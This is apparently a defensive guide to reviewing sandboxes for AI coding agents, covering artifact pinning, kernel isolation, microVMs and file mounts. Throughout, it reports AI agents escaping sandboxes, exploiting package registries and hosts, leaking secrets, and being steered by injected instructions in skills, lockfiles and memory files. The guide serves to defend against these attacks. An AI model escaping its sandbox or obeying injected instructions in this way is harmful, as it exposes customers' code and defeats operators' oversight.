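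Lockfile digests also protect the sandbox from some failures of the mirror. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69105* (2026) describes an Artifactory flaw that could let an attacker with no account put untrusted package content in the cache. An installer with a digest from an older lockfile would reject that content, but one that creates a new lockfile from the mirror's response would record the bad digest as correct.

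A coding agent's job includes editing the customer's repository, which contains the lockfile. An agent that follows an injected instruction could add a package and its matching digest together, and the installer's check would pass. The company should therefore save a copy of the lockfile outside the sandbox when the job starts and treat any later change to the lockfile as a request for approval. The pull request should make lockfile changes conspicuous, because developers rarely read lockfiles line by line.

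The mirror could refuse any package version published within the last few days, with exceptions for security fixes. This would give other people time to discover malware, and it would block some of the packages that attackers register under names that models invent. It would not help against an attacker who registers the name months in advance.

Some packages do harm before they reach a sandbox. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents got Artifactory to store a Ruby package that made Artifactory run their code when it processed the package's data. A digest check would have passed because the file was exactly what the agents had published. A mirror that opens and interprets packages therefore needs its own isolation, even if its operator thinks of it as storage.

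### Tool servers, skills and model files

A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent. If it runs on the company's own machines, the company can pin and sign it like any other program. If someone else runs it, the company has no file to check, and the operator can change the code behind the same address at any time. The company can record a digest of the tool descriptions the server sends and stop using the server if they change. This would catch an attacker who puts new instructions in a description, but not one who leaves the description alone and changes what the tool does. Encryption and certificates only confirm which server answered. The reviewer can therefore approve a remote tool's operator and permissions, but not a version of its software.

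Skills are files of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a task. They should be pinned as code is, because changing a sentence can alter the agent's actions as much as changing a line in a program. Skills are harder to review than code, since a malware scanner may not flag an instruction to include the contents of a settings file in a bug report. The company can approve the skills it supplies, but not the instruction files in customers' repositories, which may change with every job. The agent program should therefore treat those files as untrusted input, whatever their file names.

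Model files hold weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Some formats, such as pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects, can also hold instructions that run when a program opens the file. Others, such as safetensors, store only the weights and a description of their layout, so they are the better choice where the software supports them. A digest shows that the weights have not changed since approval, but nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading them. A company that uses a model over the internet receives no file to check. Providers often offer both a general model name, which they can point to a newer version, and a dated name for a fixed version. The general name works like a tag. The provider promises that the dated name will keep referring to the same version, but the company cannot verify this with a digest.

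Data files can also compromise a system. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers leak secrets and later run commands. The servers were built to read datasets from strangers, so checking provenance would not have helped much. Programs that open files from untrusted sources should run in a sandbox without access to secrets.

### Verification at load time

Companies often collect signatures and attestations but don't check them before a run starts. On Kubernetes, an admission controller can do this check, because it examines each request to start a container and can refuse or change it. iximiuz Labs' tutorial *Lesson in Kubelings* recommends rejecting images without a valid signature, so that even an attacker who controls the registry cannot get code into the cluster. This blocks new code as long as the signing keys are safe, but the attacker could still move a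 tag back to an old image that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. The controller should therefore also check the image's digest against a list of currently approved ones.

Some admission controllers replace each tag with a digest, so that every machine in a deployment runs the same image. But the controller looks up the digest when the request arrives. If someone has moved the tag since the image was approved, the controller pins the wrong image.

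A missing signature or attestation should stop the run. Registries can store signatures and bills of materials as separate files attached to an image's digest. ORAS, a project that makes tools for these files, describes a query that asks the registry for everything attached, but a corrupted registry could leave something out. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides from the security organisation OWASP, lists missing attestations and signature errors among the problems that teams meet as soon as they introduce these checks. Operators will be tempted to let a run continue when a check fails for a routine reason, so the reviewer should find out what happens when the verification service is down.

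The files can also change after the check. An undated post from OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform, explains that the platform's runtime compares each image layer with its digest during download. The author knew of no runtime that could recheck the unpacked files on disk. An agent that takes control of the machine beneath its sandbox, as one did at OpenAI on 9 July, might therefore change a cached image that had already passed the check. Linux's dm-verity feature checks each block of a read-only disk as programs read it, though an attacker who controls the kernel could bypass that too. Starting each job on a new virtual machine, with images from a source that jobs cannot modify, removes most of the opportunity for tampering.

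A reviewer can test this with a harmless image that only prints a marker. In a test copy of the environment, the reviewer moves an approved tag to the marker image and starts a job, then tries again with no signature, with a signature from the wrong identity, and with the verification service switched off. The marker should not appear in any of these tests. Trying to run an old, properly signed image then shows whether the company can withdraw an approval.

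### Does pinning delay security patches?

The main objection to pinning is that it preserves flaws along with good code. Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* also points out that pinning requires upkeep, because every new build has a new digest and a person or tool must update the configuration. A tag that follows the latest release delivers fixes without this work.

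A pinned version of Artifactory can need replacing within weeks. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) gives 12 August as the publication date for the image-cache flaw, with fixes in versions 7.146.35 and 7.161.16. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026) reports that by 28 August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), as of 28 August another flaw affected versions before 7.146.38 and 7.161.20, including the two releases that fixed the first flaw, and open-source reporting indicated that attackers were using it. A company that installed and pinned 7.161.16 on 12 August would have needed another update about sixteen days later.

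The same product also shows that newer versions are not always safer. CVE-2026-69105, the flaw that could put untrusted packages in the cache, affected versions from 7.161.0 until the fix in 7.161.16, but not the older 7.146 series. It was rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity, while the image-cache flaw, which attackers did use, was rated 5.3. Severity scores are therefore a poor basis for deciding which updates can wait. The company should set a short deadline for updating any service that supplies code to all forty runs, whatever the score.

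Pinning delays patches mostly when nobody is responsible for updating the pins. Suppose the company rebuilds its base image every seven days and tests each build for one day. A fix released at a random time then waits between one and eight days, or four and a half on average. With a rebuild every thirty days, the average wait is sixteen days. Software can propose each new digest automatically, leaving only the testing and approval. Verity's *Trust and Verification*, a supplier's account of how it builds container images, describes such an arrangement, in which package updates require a pull request that changes the recorded versions.

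On balance, the company should pin everything it can, update the pins on a schedule and have a faster route for urgent fixes. Following a moving tag would deliver updates at most a few days sooner than weekly rebuilds, and it would let anyone who took over the registry run code in every new sandbox. The faster route can skip the waiting period, but it should still check signatures and provenance, because an attacker may present a malicious release as an urgent fix.

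### Emergency revocation

Withdrawing an approval is harder than giving one. An approved image that turns out to be malicious still matches its digest and its signature is still cryptographically valid, so it will continue to pass every check described above. Deleting the image from the registry may not help, since hosts can start a cached copy without downloading it again. The company needs a list of forbidden digests that it enforces when a run starts. It also has to delete the image from the mirror and the host caches and stop any runs that have already loaded it.

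If the attacker had the signing key, the company must replace the key and stop trusting anything it signed after the theft. If the date of the theft is uncertain, rebuilding everything from reviewed source is safer than sorting good signatures from bad. Copies of the key also matter, such as those that earlier runs had left in Artifactory's cache at OpenAI. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts in the first hours of 20 July, and the company started to rebuild the whole cluster. Removing the accounts alone would not have been enough, because anyone who still had a valid signing key could have made new administrator tokens.

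A company can practise revocation before it needs it. In the example system, the reviewer could publish a harmless test package, let several runs install it, and then ask the operators to revoke it. The reviewer would record how long it takes until no run can install or execute the package, including runs that started before the request.

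## What separates the agent's code from the host?

Even a run that loads only approved files can execute code that nobody at the company has seen, because customers supply the tests and the model writes new commands as it works. This code can calculate on its own, but to open a file, start a program or send data, it has to make a system call to a kernel. Code that exploits a flaw in the host's kernel may be able to take over the host and the other thirty-nine runs on it. Sandbox designs differ mainly in which kernel receives these calls and how much of the host's software the agent's code can reach.

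### What the Linux kernel can restrict

Container engines and similar tools build a sandbox on Linux by combining several kernel mechanisms, since Linux has no single sandbox feature. Each mechanism leaves gaps for the others to cover.

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that processes normally share, such as the list of running programs, the network interfaces or the directory tree. A process in its own process namespace can't stop a program outside that namespace because it has no process ID for that program.

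Capabilities divide up the powers of root, the Linux administrator account. There are about forty, including permission to change network settings and to load code into the kernel. A container engine can start a process with only a few of them. Some are very broad. CAP_SYS_ADMIN, for example, covers mounting file systems and dozens of unrelated operations, so a process with it is nearly as powerful as root.

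It's safer to run the agent's code as an unprivileged user than as root. Some software requires root, and a user namespace can provide this by making a process root inside the namespace while the kernel treats it as an unprivileged user everywhere else. But user namespaces also let unprivileged users reach kernel code that previously only root could reach, so some Linux distributions restrict them.

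Seccomp filters system calls with a small program in the kernel, which allows or refuses each call based on its number and raw arguments. The filter can't read memory that an argument points to, so it can block all attempts to open files but can't allow or refuse them by file name.

A process with no special privileges can use Landlock to give up access to directories and, on newer kernels, network ports. Neither that process nor any program it starts can get the access back.

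Mandatory access control, which Linux offers through modules such as AppArmor and SELinux, also limits access to files and other resources, but the administrator writes the policy. A file's owner can't override that policy, whereas ordinary file permissions let the owner open the file to everyone.

All of these checks run inside the kernel that the agent's code calls. gVisor's developers, who make an alternative, describe a workload confined in this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". They also point out that a seccomp filter protects well only if someone has tailored it to one program's needs. A coding agent's next job may use any compiler or test tool, so its filter is hard to tailor and has to allow most of the calls such tools make.

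### One file access in four designs

Suppose that a test script in run A opens fixtures.json, a file in the customer's repository.

In a restricted process, the request goes straight to the host's kernel. *Sandlock* presents such a design for code that agents run on developers' own machines. In its simplest configuration, the seccomp filter lets the call continue, Landlock checks that the file is in a permitted directory, and the kernel opens it. Other decisions depend on details known only while the program runs, such as the address of a network connection. For those calls, the filter pauses the script and passes the request to a supervisor process outside the sandbox.

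If the supervisor checked an address and then let the kernel continue, another thread of the script could replace the address in between. To avoid this race, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. Isolation depends on the supervisor, the policy and the host's kernel. A flaw in any kernel code that the script can still call may let the script take over the host.

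In a container, the request also goes to the host's kernel, but the kernel looks up the file name in the container's own directory tree. The container's capabilities, seccomp filter and mandatory access policy also apply. The container runtime takes no part in the call, but it had to set up these restrictions before the script started, so isolation depends on the runtime as well as the kernel. A kernel flaw can expose as much as it would in a restricted process.

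gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This is an ordinary program, the Sentry, that reimplements Linux's system calls in the programming language Go. The Sentry intercepts the script's request and handles it in its own code. Because fixtures.json is on the host, the Sentry gets access to it from a helper process called the Gofer and then reads it with a host system call of its own. The script never chooses the arguments of that call. Some requests need no host call at all. If the script asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a list that it keeps.

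According to gVisor's developers, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. This may overstate the separation, because the Sentry intercepts calls using a feature of the host's kernel, either seccomp or KVM (Linux's support for virtual machines). The script might be able to exploit a flaw in that feature directly. An attacker who took over only the Sentry would normally still be unable to open host files or create network sockets.

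In a microVM, the request goes to the guest kernel, a complete Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. If the file's contents are not already in memory, the guest kernel reads them from a virtual disk. On the host, the hypervisor runs the guest on the processor, and the virtual machine monitor emulates disks, network cards and other devices. An attacker who exploits the guest kernel controls the virtual machine, which contains only run A. To escape it, the attacker needs another flaw in the hypervisor, the monitor or the processor. The KVM hypervisor is part of the host's kernel, so flaws in that kernel still matter, but only those that a guest can reach.

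| Design | Code that must be correct | What a flaw in the host's kernel can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Host's kernel, supervisor | The host and every run, if the filter allows a call that reaches the flaw |
| Container | Host's kernel, container runtime | The same |
| gVisor | Sentry, Gofer and the kernel feature that intercepts calls | The host, if the attacker can reach the flaw through that feature or has taken over the Sentry |
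| MicroVM | Hypervisor, virtual machine monitor, processor | The host, if the flaw is within a guest's reach |

In every design, the agent's code runs directly on the host's processor, so no design by itself stops runs from exchanging data through a shared cache, as OpenAI's agents did in the company's tests. gVisor's *Security Model* leaves defence against hardware attacks to the host. It also warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system more secure, because the code that imitates a device can be more complicated than a system call. gVisor competes with virtual machines, but a reviewer should still check how many virtual devices a guest has.

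### Which settings does the reviewer inspect?

Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that every successful container escape in SandboxEscapeBench, a March 2026 benchmark, relied on a known misconfiguration or a publicly disclosed flaw. Agents have since found previously unknown flaws in the software that supports sandboxes, and Just Security notes that they used many such flaws in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Correct settings are therefore no longer sufficient, but an agent may still be able to escape a misconfigured container without exploiting a software flaw.

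| Setting | What the example should have | Risk otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Off for every run | The container gets all capabilities and the host's devices |
| Added capabilities | None | One broad capability may be enough to control the host |
| Host namespaces | None shared with a run | The run can see the host's processes or contact services meant only for the host |
| Runtime socket | Absent from the sandbox | The run can start new containers with access of its choice |
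| Devices | Only those the job needs | Each device exposes more host code, and a disk device may expose the host's files |
| User | Unprivileged on the host | Code that gets out of the container is root on the host |
| Seccomp and mandatory access control | Both in force | The run can reach more of the kernel |

A runtime socket is the local connection through which other programs send commands to the container service. Developers sometimes put it inside a container so that a build job can create its own containers. The service usually runs as root and creates containers without checking what they are for, so access to the socket amounts to control of the host.

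The reviewer should read these settings from a running sandbox, because the control plane may start something different from the template. For example, gVisor's developers describe a flaw in the container service that starts a container without gVisor. Reading the kernel log is a harmless way to check for this. Inside a gVisor sandbox, the log contains joke messages that the Sentry generates, such as one about committing a treasure map to memory. A reviewer who finds the host's log or an error instead should ask which runtime is in use. The reviewer should also check whether host networking or directfs is enabled, because host networking lets the Sentry create sockets on the host and directfs lets it open files there.

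For microVMs, the reviewer should check the list of virtual devices in place of much of the table. Shared directories, graphics and displays add host code that a guest can attack. The reviewer should also check which user the virtual machine monitor runs as and what an agent could do if it took over the monitor. gVisor's *Security Model* notes that this host code often has no sandbox of its own.

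Kernel features vary by version, and software can handle a missing one badly. Sandlock needs a version of Landlock that arrived with Linux 6.12 and does not start on older kernels, which is the right behaviour. With other tools, the reviewer should check whether a missing feature stops the run or only produces a warning.

### How long do hosts wait for patches?

A kernel's version number is a poor guide to its security, because distributions often add fixes to old versions without changing the main number. Installing a fixed kernel has no effect until the host restarts, unless the operator uses live patching. The reviewer should therefore compare the kernel running on each host with the distribution's list of fixes.

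A review should measure the delay from the day a fix becomes public to the day the last host is using it. If the distribution takes ten days to package a fix, the company installs updates every seven days, and it needs two more days to move runs off the hosts and restart them, the last host gets the fix after 12 to 19 days. During that time, anyone can work out the flaw from the published fix, and agents now do this quickly.

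Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) tested an ordinary virtual machine on an engineer's computer against an OpenAI cybersecurity model. The model first used a flaw whose fix the engineer had not installed. After a full update, it used flaws whose fixes the distribution had not shipped. After the engineer rebuilt the supporting software from its latest source, the model found flaws that nobody had reported. The post counts three escapes, although the first attempt only crashed the host. One of the missing fixes had no public vulnerability number, so a scanner that searches by number would have missed it.

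The same model did not escape from Firecracker, a microVM system with few virtual devices, but it made the host lock up through kernel flaws that already had fixes. In the example, a lock-up would stop all forty runs. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) introduced the test with "It won't work", which is fair for the off-the-shelf virtual machine tested but too strong for microVMs in general. One failed attempt does not show that Firecracker is safe, either, and Trail of Bits suggests that the model might have succeeded with more time.

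### What have recent designs measured?

Sandlock is meant to have low enough overhead to run each command in its own sandbox. SideKernel is a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, and its developer focused on convenience.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) assumes that the agent will take over its virtual machine's kernel and that the host may also be hostile. It gives each agent two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor and firmware protect from the host. The agent runs in one, while the other holds the policy and carries out every file and network request that the policy permits. Enforcement depends on the hardware, the firmware and the software in the second machine, but not on the host's kernel.

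| Test | Hardware | Workload | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sandlock*, start-up | Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory, Linux 6.18 | Printing with echo, median of 20 runs | No sandbox; Docker running as root | About 5 ms added; Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| *Sandlock*, throughput | Same | Redis database, 100,000 requests from 50 clients | Same | No measurable loss; Docker reached about 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
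| Abdollahi and colleagues, files | Radxa Rock 5B+ board; 3 virtual processors and 3 GB in total | Reads and writes of 4 KB and 1 MB | One confidential virtual machine with direct disk access | Up to 14% overhead, but 35% lower throughput when each write had to reach the disk |
| Abdollahi and colleagues, network | Same | Messages of 64 bytes to 256 KB; ten-second transfers | Two processes in one confidential virtual machine | 64-byte round trip 12% faster; throughput 51–70% lower |
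| Abdollahi and colleagues, agent tasks | Same | 12 tasks with the OpenClaw agent, six runs each | Agent and supervisor in one confidential virtual machine | 7% more time on average |
| *SideKernel*, features | Macs with M1 and M4 chips | 23 pass-or-fail tests of built-in features | Four other microVM sandboxes | 19 passes, level with Docker Sandboxes; the other three passed 12 each |

Sandlock's short start-up time matters if every command gets a new sandbox. For 200 commands, it would add about one second, while Docker would add roughly 53 seconds at the measured rate. The example company starts only one sandbox per job, so faster start-up gives it little reason to let customers share a kernel. The Redis test used only fixed rules that the kernel can enforce alone. When a rule names particular hosts, each message passes through the supervisor, and a small round trip took 55 microseconds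 instead of 20. The extra time hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply.

*Sandlock* also describes ten tests of the restrictions, such as trying to read a forbidden file or connect to a forbidden host, and all ten gave the intended result. The tests tried ordinary operations and did not attack the supervisor or the kernel. The paper leaves kernel flaws out of scope.

Airlock's summary reports a loss of under 15% in file performance and small-message latency. The file figure doesn't hold when a program forces each write to disk, as databases often do. The smallest messages showed no loss. The network baseline was a connection inside one virtual machine, which is much faster than most outside links. Even the slowest Airlock transfer, at 4.1 gigabits per second, was faster than the board's 2.5-gigabit network port, but halving the bandwidth might matter more on a server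 with a faster port.

No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so the board imitated them in software and the results are approximate. The 7% for agent tasks is also small partly because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model, while local work took 33% longer. Memory could be the bigger obstacle for the example company, because the second virtual machine had 1 GB in the prototype and forty of that size would use well over half of the host's 64 GiB.

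SideKernel has no speed measurements and has not had a formal security review, and its developer wrote the tests it passed. The survey behind it is more informative, covering 68 people who used coding agents. Of these, 26 (38%) were running a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Most of those 35 had never considered it. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were setting up tools from scratch and getting network connections to work, each reported by 8 people.

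The respondents came largely from the developer's contacts and courses, and a third worked in security, so he expects the real share of sandbox users to be lower. But 7 of the 35 who had never used a sandbox said the one built into their agent was sufficient. Counting them as users would raise the share to 49%. Some of these 7 may have been mistaken, since 59 of the 68 respondents used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default.

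### When is a container enough?

A container is a defensible choice when a flaw in the host's kernel would expose only what the agent's code could already reach. That could be true of a physical or virtual machine that serves one customer, holds no other secrets and is reset to a clean state after each job. Even then, the container is useful because it keeps the customer's tests away from the agent program and limits the damage from accidents. Its settings and patches still need checking, since an agent that controls the machine can use the machine's network access.

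The forty runs in the example do not meet this condition, because one kernel flaw would give a hostile customer access to thirty-nine other companies' repositories. *Sandlock* itself recommends a microVM when hostile customers share a machine. The company could give each run its own microVM, or give each customer a virtual machine and use containers inside it. If its cloud provider doesn't allow virtual machines inside rented ones, gVisor is a reasonable substitute, because its default method of intercepting calls needs no virtualisation hardware.

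The main objection to microVMs is their overhead. gVisor's developers point out that each microVM needs a full kernel and memory set aside in advance, whereas gVisor can take memory from the host and return it as needed. At up to 1.6 GiB per run, the example company might have to fit fewer runs on each machine. Any extra machines would be an ordinary business expense, which seems modest compared with the harm of exposing every customer on a host.

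### What does a microVM leave exposed?

Suppose the company moves all forty runs into microVMs, as OpenAI did with workloads in its affected environment. Run A still has the customer's source code, a Git token and a connection to the package mirror, because the job needs them. If an injected instruction gets the agent to copy the source code into a public branch, the customer loses the code even though the hypervisor works correctly, because the guest kernel sends the data, the network rules allow the connection and the Git service accepts the token.

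*SideKernel* states some of these risks explicitly. It automatically mounts the user's current directory in the microVM and lists as an accepted risk that the agent may read, change or destroy anything there. It also makes any network port the agent opens available on the Mac, so a malicious agent could offer the user a harmful service. Both features address complaints in the survey, so an operator can have good practical reasons to use them even though they weaken a strong boundary.

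Stronger isolation doesn't remove the problem. Abdollahi and colleagues keep real credentials out of the agent's virtual machine, but their guarantees don't cover misuse of authorised remote services. gVisor's project page also advises being careful about what data a container is given.

Sandlock can split a job into stages, so that one stage reads private data without network access and passes its output to another that has network access but can't open the original files. The kernel enforces this split but doesn't inspect the data passed between them, so a compromised first stage can still put private data in its output.

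In the example, the reviewer should assume that the agent controls the guest kernel from the moment the job starts. They can then list every directory, secret, open port and service available inside the microVM and ask the company which ones the job doesn't need.

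## Which files can the agent read or change?

Most of the directories on that list will be mounts, which deliberately give the sandbox access to host files. For each mount, the reviewer needs to know whether the agent can change the files and which programs will read them afterwards.

### How a mount crosses the boundary

A bind mount makes a host directory appear inside a container at a path the operator chooses. OpenClaw's *Multiple folders for one agent* describes the usual notation, which gives the host directory, the path inside the sandbox and either "ro" for read-only or "rw" for read-write access. The container uses the host's kernel, so a script in the container and a program on the host can open the same file.

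A microVM's kernel can't access the host's disk, so software on the host has to pass the files through. One common method is VirtioFS, which presents a host directory to the guest as a virtual device. airlock, a small sandbox tool (not Abdollahi and colleagues' Airlock), creates one device for each shared directory, according to its *Mounts* documentation. When the virtual machine starts, the guest mounts each share under /mnt, and a supervisor then makes it available at the path where the agent expects it.

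Either the host or the guest can enforce limits on a shared directory, but an agent that controls the guest kernel can bypass any limit that only the guest enforces. To check whether the host enforces read-only access, a reviewer can become root in a test sandbox, try to make each read-only mount writable, and then try to change a marker file on it.

According to the security company Accomplish AI, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, relied on the guest operating system to keep the agent away from the user's files. *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (The Hacker News, 2026), which draws on findings the company shared before publication, reports that Cowork's local mode gave the virtual machine write access to the Mac's entire file system but let only the guest's root user reach it, so an agent that became root could read and change the user's files.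 Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The next version ran in the cloud by default, but *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* (The Next Web) notes that people who still ran it locally remained exposed unless they tightened the settings themselves.

If only the user's chosen folders had been shared, a flaw in the guest kernel would have given the agent control of the virtual machine and little else. Accomplish AI recommends sharing only those folders, or at least making the share of the whole disk read-only. The read-only share would be much weaker protection, since the agent could still read the user's private keys.

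Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Cowork's first version as mounting only the selected workspace and a settings folder, with nothing else on the host visible. The design may have changed later, or the description may cover only what an ordinary guest user could see. In either case, a reviewer who listed the directories from an ordinary guest account could have concluded that nothing else was shared, so the list of shares should come from the host's configuration of the virtual machine.

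According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, only existing desktop deployments can still run local sessions. A cloud session requests local files through the desktop app, which allows access only to folders the user has connected. Anthropic's servers process any file the agent opens, so users give up some privacy to reduce the risk to the rest of the disk.

### Read-only, writable, temporary and copied files

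A read-only mount stops an agent from changing files but not from reading them. Anthropic's documentation for managed versions of Claude Desktop therefore warns administrators against listing a user's home folder, even as read-only. It adds that the read-only setting on a home folder prevents changes in Cowork but not in the same app's coding sessions. A reviewer should test each setting in every mode the product offers.

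With a writable mount, the agent's changes reach the host immediately. Cowork also has a mode that allows writing but not deletion. This should prevent some accidents, though the agent can presumably still overwrite a file's contents.

A temporary file system usually keeps its files in memory. In the sandbox software BoxLite, /tmp and /dev/shm work this way and disappear with the sandbox. These files use up the run's memory, so a test that writes 1 GiB to /tmp would leave a run in the example with only 0.6 GiB for everything else.

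A copy gives the agent its own version of the files, and its changes stay there until they are copied out. Copying large directories for every run would waste disk space, so many container systems use an overlay, which combines a shared read-only directory with a private layer for each run's changes. The agent sees an ordinary writable directory.

Overlays are useful for caches. Suppose the example company speeds up installation by mounting one directory of downloaded packages in all forty runs. If the runs can write to that directory, the company reopens the 1,560 routes between runs that it closed by removing write access to the mirror. With an overlay, each run can add packages without affecting the others.

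Docker's agent sandboxes each have their own package installations and image caches, but several sandboxes can share a store of skills. A sandbox with write access to the store can change instructions or scripts that an agent later uses in another sandbox, even one with read-only access. Docker's security overview gives the store's default access as read-only in one passage and read-write in another, so a reviewer should check the access in a running sandbox.

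### Links, owners and special files

File rules usually name paths, but a path can lead to a file somewhere else. A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, and a program that opens the link normally gets whatever is at that path. If a customer's repository contains a link to /etc/passwd, a test script that follows it in the sandbox reads the sandbox's copy of that file, while a program on the host that follows it reads the host's copy.

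The host program should first resolve the path by following every link and every ".." (the parent directory), and then check that the result is inside a permitted directory. Anthropic stresses this order in its account of Cowork. The host program must also check the path and open the file in one operation, or the agent could change a link in between. For this reason, Rivet, which makes another sandbox, says it resolves and confines the path on each operation.

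Operators also have to write their rules for resolved paths, the ones reached after following any links. On a Mac, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp, and according to Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments, the Mac's built-in sandbox checks /private/tmp. A rule that allowed only /tmp would not let a program write there.

Resolving paths doesn't help with hard links, which are additional names for the same file. If a file in the workspace is a hard link to a file elsewhere on the host, the agent can read and change that file through a permitted path. Docker's *Isolation layers* says that Docker's file policies do not block this. The operator can look for files with more than one name before sharing a directory.

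Linux records a file's owner and group as numbers, so a file owned by user 1000 in the sandbox may belong to a different account on the host. Workmux is a tool that can run coding agents in containers. Its documentation page *Container backend* warns that hosts and images often assign different numbers to the same group, which matters when a group controls access to a device. If a run writes to a shared directory as root, the files may also belong to root on the host. Linux can mark a program to run with its owner's powers, so the host should mount shared directories with the options that ignore this mark and any device files.

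A socket appears in a directory like a file, but it connects to a running program. A read-only mount does not disable it, since sending a request through a socket does not change the file. An operator who shares a directory for its status files can therefore expose the runtime socket by accident. The reviewer should search every mounted directory for sockets and devices and ask for the removal of any that the job doesn't need.

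### Docker's three workspace designs

Docker's documentation offers three ways to give an agent a project.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| No host mount: the agent works on the sandbox's own disk | The host's project, from both reading and changes | The user has to bring the code in and get the results out; deleting the sandbox deletes any work left there |
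| Private clone: the agent edits a copy, and the original is read-only | The original files and Git settings, from changes | The user has to fetch the changes, or the agent has to push them to a server |
| Direct mount: the agent edits the original | Host files outside the shared directory, apart from hard-linked ones | The user has to check the changes before using the project |

An agent working in a private clone still has read-only access to the original files, including those that Git ignores, such as a .env file with passwords in it. The clone's main benefit is that even an agent with full control of the virtual machine cannot alter the user's working files or Git hooks. It also lets the user and the agent run Git commands at the same time without interfering with each other. According to Docker's *Workflow patterns*, users can't switch an existing sandbox from a clone to a direct mount,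 so anyone who wants to change has to create a new sandbox.

Direct mounts suit developers who want to see the agent's edits appear in their editor and run the result immediately. That is also risky, because the next program that reads the file gets the agent's edit unchecked.

The example company should use no host mount. Its customers already receive their results as pull requests, so they lose nothing, and each run can start with a fresh copy of one repository. A private clone would be worse if the company mounted a host directory containing many customers' repositories as the read-only original, because every run could then read all of them.

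### Programs that trust the agent's files later

A file the agent writes can cause harm after the run has ended, when a program outside the sandbox reads it. Some editors run tasks from a settings file when a developer opens the project. Build tools run commands from files such as package.json, and a continuous integration (CI) service, which builds and tests each new version of a project, follows instructions in the repository's files. Git hooks are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as when a developer commits a change. They are especially easy to miss because Git keeps them in its .git directory and does not show them when a developer asks what has changed.

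A coding agent can run a project's code before the user has agreed to anything. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a repository's settings, including its hooks, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept before it uses project settings. A reviewer can test for this with a project whose start-up hook only creates a marker file. If the reviewer declines to trust the project, the file should not appear.

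Plain text can also cause harm. Anthropic warns that a hidden instruction in a saved memory or an instruction file will return to the model's context each time the agent starts, so one successful injection can affect many later sessions.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven cases in which the security company Pillar got coding agents from Cursor, OpenAI and Google to escape their sandboxes, nearly always by having the agent write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or accepted as safe. Cursor and OpenAI patched the flaws specific to their products, and Pillar says that another flaw, which affected both companies and Google's Gemini CLI, has been fixed. Google accepted two reports about its Antigravity editor as valid but lowered their severity, on the grounds that an attacker would first have to deceive the user or get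 them to trust a malicious repository. *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* (The Next Web) reports that Google did not patch these two flaws.

Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handoff, so it has an interest in making the problem look widespread, but the vendors' patches support its findings. Google's reasoning might be fair for a developer who opens only familiar projects, but it would not be a good reason for the example company to wait, since it accepts repositories from anyone who pays.

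### NVIDIA's rules for writing files

The first of two mandatory limits on writing in NVIDIA's guidance is that the operating system must block writes outside the active workspace. Users may approve exceptions individually, but the organisation should keep a list of sensitive paths, such as shell start-up files and configuration directories, that stay blocked even with user approval.

NVIDIA also says that an agent must not change any agent configuration file, even inside the workspace. The rule covers hooks, skills, tool-server settings and instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. No approval can override it, so users have to make any changes by hand. The rule is this strict because hooks and tool-server start-up commands often run outside the sandbox. The agent can write to the rest of the workspace without asking.

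Anthropic's usage data somewhat supports the ban on approvals, since Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who accepts nearly everything is likely to miss a harmful one.

A ban on agents writing to their own configuration files is hard to apply literally, because running all of Claude Code in a sandbox requires write access to its configuration paths, according to Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments. An operator can largely solve this by giving each run a private copy of those files and discarding it afterwards. The settings that later runs will use stay out of the agent's reach. The agent could still change its own settings during the run, so no important limit should depend on them.

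The example company needs to go further than NVIDIA. NVIDIA only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, but the company should require it because its service holds other companies' source code. NVIDIA's ban also leaves out ordinary build files, which a coding agent has to edit, so the company will have to inspect those files before they leave the sandbox.

### A mount table for the example

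The reviewer can ask the company to fill in a table like this one and then compare it with the shares the host actually provides. The paths are examples.

| Path | Access | Reason | Later reader | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /usr, /lib, /etc | Read-only | Tools, libraries and system settings | Every program in the run | Writing fails, even as root in the guest |
| /workspace | Private writable copy | Editing and testing the project | Pull-request tool, developers, CI service | Only inspected changes leave the sandbox |
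| /packages | Shared read-only directory with a private layer | Faster installation | Installers in all forty runs | A marker written in one run never appears in another |
| /agent | Read-only | Approved settings, skills and tool descriptions | Agent program, in this run and later ones | The digest is the same after the run |
| /tmp | Temporary and private | Scratch files | Programs in the same run | The size limit works and a new run finds the directory empty |
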